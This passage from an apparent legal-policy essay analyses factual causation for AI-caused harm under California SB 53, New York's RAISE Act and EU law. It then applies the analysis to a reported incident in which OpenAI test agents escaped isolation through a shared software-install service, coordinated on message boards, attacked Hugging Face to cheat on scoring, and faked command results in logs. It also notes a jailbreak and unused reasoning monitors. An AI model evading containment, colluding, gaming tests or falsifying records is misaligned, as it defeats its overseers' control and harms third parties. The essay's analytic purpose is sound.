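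An assessment of marginal risk can also miss a large increase that happens all at once. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would raise the success rate from 6% to 12%. Each can say that its own release makes no difference because the other model will be available anyway. The increase is overdetermined because either release would be enough to cause it, so the success rate would stay at 6% only if both companies held back.

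A developer should therefore count a rival's model in the baseline only if attackers can already get it and nobody can withdraw it. An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded meets this condition, but a planned release does not. Even then, the comparison shows only the effect of one company's decision. To measure the combined effect of all the releases, someone has to keep running trials with an internet-only group. Righetti proposes running them about every six months. Their results can be compared with those from 2025, when 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks.

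## What the law asks about AI components and who must prove it

AI laws now contain causal language, and their wording affects which components count. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

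SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". The phrase seems looser than the but-for test, since something can contribute to harm that would have happened anyway. It also seems stricter than the NESS test, which counts trivial contributors. A court might read it like "substantial factor", the phrase in California's standard jury instruction on causation. That instruction requires more than a remote or trivial factor. It also excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it, but judges omit this rule when two independent causes were each sufficient to cause the harm.

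Other parts of SB 53 use stricter words. Developers must report a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" and unauthorized access to a model's weights that "results in" death or bodily injury. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that when a drug is not shown to be enough to kill by itself, a death "results from" it only if the user would have lived without it. The Court noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead.

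### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This works like a but-for test for information. If a user could have read the same instructions on a website, the law excludes the risk from the model's answer, even if the user relied on it.

The exclusion also sets the baseline for information. Because a website counts as an alternative source but a rival company's chatbot does not, California compares a model with the internet alone, as most uplift trials do. Developers compare it with other models when they assess marginal risk. The exclusion doesn't obviously cover advice tailored to one person's failed experiment, since there may be no public page with anything similar.

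SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The exclusion repeats the phrase without explaining it, but an ablation could help test whether it applies. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, the scaffold would probably have found all nine security flaws without its small model. If the same were true with a larger model, its developer could argue for the exclusion. But if the larger model could also have found the flaws without the scaffold's handmade components, removing the model would still change nothing. Under the but-for test, the model would then be excused even though it was sufficient for the harm.

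New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains the same causal words and exclusions as California's law (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). An earlier version of the Act was narrower. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a test that depends on both how likely the harm was and what caused it.

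These definitions determine what developers must assess and report, not whom they must compensate. The Assembly's version of the New York amendment, posted on the New York State Senate website, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but gives injured people no new right to sue. It also lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm.

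Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The causal definitions would not apply to those models, however much they contributed to a harm.

### Modified models and defective components in Europe

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, such as the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. Riegler and colleagues explain that under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

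For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modifier to become a provider is 10²⁵ operations. This rule counts the compute used for a modification, not the modification's effect. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can bring out a hidden skill with a tiny fraction of that compute, and building a scaffold uses no training compute. Either could be a but-for cause of a dangerous capability without making anyone a provider under the rule. The rule's advantage is that regulators can check it without running an experiment.

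The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company could not claim if an AI system attacked its servers. Under Article 8, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the component made the whole product defective. Article 11 gives that maker a defense if the defect came from the design of the finished product.

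The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10, a court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

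### Who has the evidence

In American injury law, the person who sues usually has to prove factual causation. Section 28 of the third Restatement of Torts shifts this burden to the defendants in some cases. The classic example is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that his own shot had not caused the injury.

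The burden of proof shifts only if the injured person sues everyone who might have caused the harm. The injured person must also show that each defendant wrongfully exposed them to a risk of physical harm, that at least one defendant caused the harm, and that the injured person could not reasonably be expected to prove which one did. Cases involving an AI supply chain will rarely meet these conditions. A company that published an ordinary dataset probably did nothing wrong, and many cyberattacks cause no physical harm.

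Shifting the burden of proof would not solve the problem of overdetermination either. In the three-component system, suppose one company supplied the specialist text, D, and another the retrieval tool, R. Each company can show that the system keeps the capability without its component, so both escape liability under the but-for test. The same could happen with the EU's presumptions if a national court used that test. To avoid this result, a court would need a rule like section 27 or the NESS test.

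The evidence is usually in the hands of the companies that an injured person would sue.

| What someone wants to test | What they need | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training data was necessary | The data and enough compute to retrain the model | The model's developer |
| Whether fine-tuning was necessary | The weights before and after fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone if both versions are open-weight |
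| Whether the scaffold was necessary | Its code, instructions and tools | The company that assembled the system |
| What happened in one incident | Complete logs | The company that ran the system |

An outsider with open weights can test different scaffolds or fine-tune the model, but can't tell from the weights what was in its training data. With a closed model, an outsider may be able to do little more than send prompts, and the company may have changed the model since the incident. Without better evidence, an injured person might rely on an uplift trial with a relative risk above two, but such a trial can't show which component was responsible.

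The new laws give governments more access than they give the public. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from public-records laws. California lets developers redact the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. Those records could help a court, though the rule doesn't require developers to keep old weights or logs.

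### The company that builds the scaffold

Riegler and colleagues argue that no role in current EU law clearly fits a company that assembles a scaffold around someone else's model. The company did not develop the model, and it may not legally be a deployer, distributor or importer. Yet its work can turn a model that finds few security flaws into a system that finds many. They propose that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies a similar principle by requiring manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they integrate, including open-source ones. The paper leaves open who should pay if a scaffold causes harm.

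The AI Act may already cover these companies, because it treats anyone who develops a system and puts it into service as a provider. Riegler and colleagues reply that companies often use test scaffolds internally and never sell them. This reply is weak, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. But the Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so an internal test scaffold may still fall outside it.

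Their other replies are stronger. The rule on substantial modification applies only to a system that is already high-risk, and a general-purpose model may not be one. Companies that build on such models have fairly light duties, which mostly concern information and do not clearly require them to test for offensive capabilities.

Another objection is that criminals would ignore a duty to assess their scaffolds. The authors agree but say the duty is meant for evaluators, buyers and others who report or rely on capability scores. It would make those scores more accurate but would not directly stop an attack.

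They also consider the argument that restricting models still stops the typical attacker, who lacks the expertise to build a good scaffold. They answer that policy mainly targets state-aligned groups and organized criminals, who have that expertise, and that anyone can copy a published scaffold. They concede a lot here, because stopping most unskilled attackers would still prevent some harm. They also accept that restrictions gain time, and that developers have a reason to restrict a model when they can't predict what it will be able to do with other people's scaffolds.

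In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and the company disabled both for everyone. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially asked the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. The finding therefore depended on a model, a prompt and a task, but the order restricted only one of these components, the models. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, which is a but-for argument. The government lifted the order on June 30, after its researchers tested the safeguards.

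Anthropic later drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. This baseline appears to include rival models, unlike California's exclusion for public information.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some found a way to use a shared service for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and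 datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The table applies the but-for and NESS tests to the published facts. This analysis is the writer's own, and no court has ruled on what caused the break-in.

| Factor | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical agent among the 700 | Probably not | Only if its work contributed to the break-in | Its log, and records of who used its findings |
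| The main message board | Probably not | Yes | New runs with that board blocked, then with every channel blocked |
| The internal research model | Unclear | Yes | The same test with only other models |
| The failure to isolate the agents | Yes | Yes | Logs of every route to the internet |
| The lack of monitoring | Unclear | Probably | A replay of the monitor, and records of how staff handled alerts |

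An agent could take part in the attack without being a cause of its success. If an agent only repeated other agents' work and nobody used its results, it was not a cause under either test. The agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers was a NESS cause, even if another agent would have found it an hour later.

The agent that started the main message board is a harder case. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so they would probably have found a way to communicate without this agent. But METR believes this agent also prompted the search for Hugging Face login credentials. Without it, the other agents might still have worked together but attacked someone else, so it may have been a but-for cause of the attack on Hugging Face but not of the agents' cooperation.

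OpenAI had already unintentionally removed an earlier message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents overloaded the shared service in early July, and that rebuilding it erased their messages. Agents created new boards soon after the tests resumed. This accidental ablation suggests that no single board was necessary, but some means of communication may have been. METR judges that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

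About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits, so the research model may not have been necessary for every step. OpenAI could find out whether it was necessary for the whole attack by repeating the test with only GPT-5.6 Sol on an isolated copy of the systems involved. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights, a sensible precaution that also prevented outsiders, including METR, from running experiments on it.

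OpenAI has published one result that resembles an ablation. In an evaluation created after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and standing instructions. This suggests that the test setup contributed to the attack. But OpenAI changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show their separate effects.

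The choice of tasks may have contributed too. The test included 898 tasks, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents given tasks they couldn't solve had more reason to look for ways to cheat. Repeating the test without those tasks would show whether the attack depended on them.

The overall failure of isolation was a but-for cause, because the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without reaching the internet. An individual flaw may not have been a but-for cause, because the agents soon got back online after OpenAI closed one route they had used to gain extra privileges in early July.

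The lack of monitoring resembles Fischer's case of the rental car with bad brakes, in which two safeguards failed. OpenAI did not run its monitor of agents' written reasoning on these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favorable, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert. One team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

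Even with unusual access, outside investigators had trouble establishing what happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Most were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the report. Many transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained command results faked by the agents recorded in them. The examples METR found were small tests, but they show that an investigator applying the NESS test can't assume the logs are accurate.

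### When a cause is not to blame

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, citing the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is mainly an argument about responsibility. Whether an attack was foreseeable is a separate question from whether any particular safety failure was necessary for it.

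California may not need to prove which component caused the July attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. For an order about future conduct, evidence of a continuing danger may matter more than a full explanation of one attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

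OpenAI says that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, OpenAI's decisions may still have contributed to the attack. The attorney general also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports.

Several people who did nothing wrong may also have contributed something necessary to the break-in. The attack exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, so those flaws may have been but-for causes, but this doesn't make Hugging Face responsible for the break-in. The people who built the security test accidentally included impossible tasks. If the agents would not have tried to cheat without those tasks, including them was a but-for cause too. To hold any of these people liable,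 a court would also have to find that they had a legal duty, failed to meet it, and caused a kind of harm that the duty was meant to prevent.

OpenAI developed the models, ran the scaffold and was responsible for isolating the agents, so the gap that Riegler and colleagues identify in the law matters little here. It would matter more if one company had supplied a base model with accurate warnings about what it could do, another had built a scaffold that removed the model's safeguards, and a third had run the system without isolating it. All three contributions could be necessary for an attack, yet the base model's supplier might have done nothing wrong.
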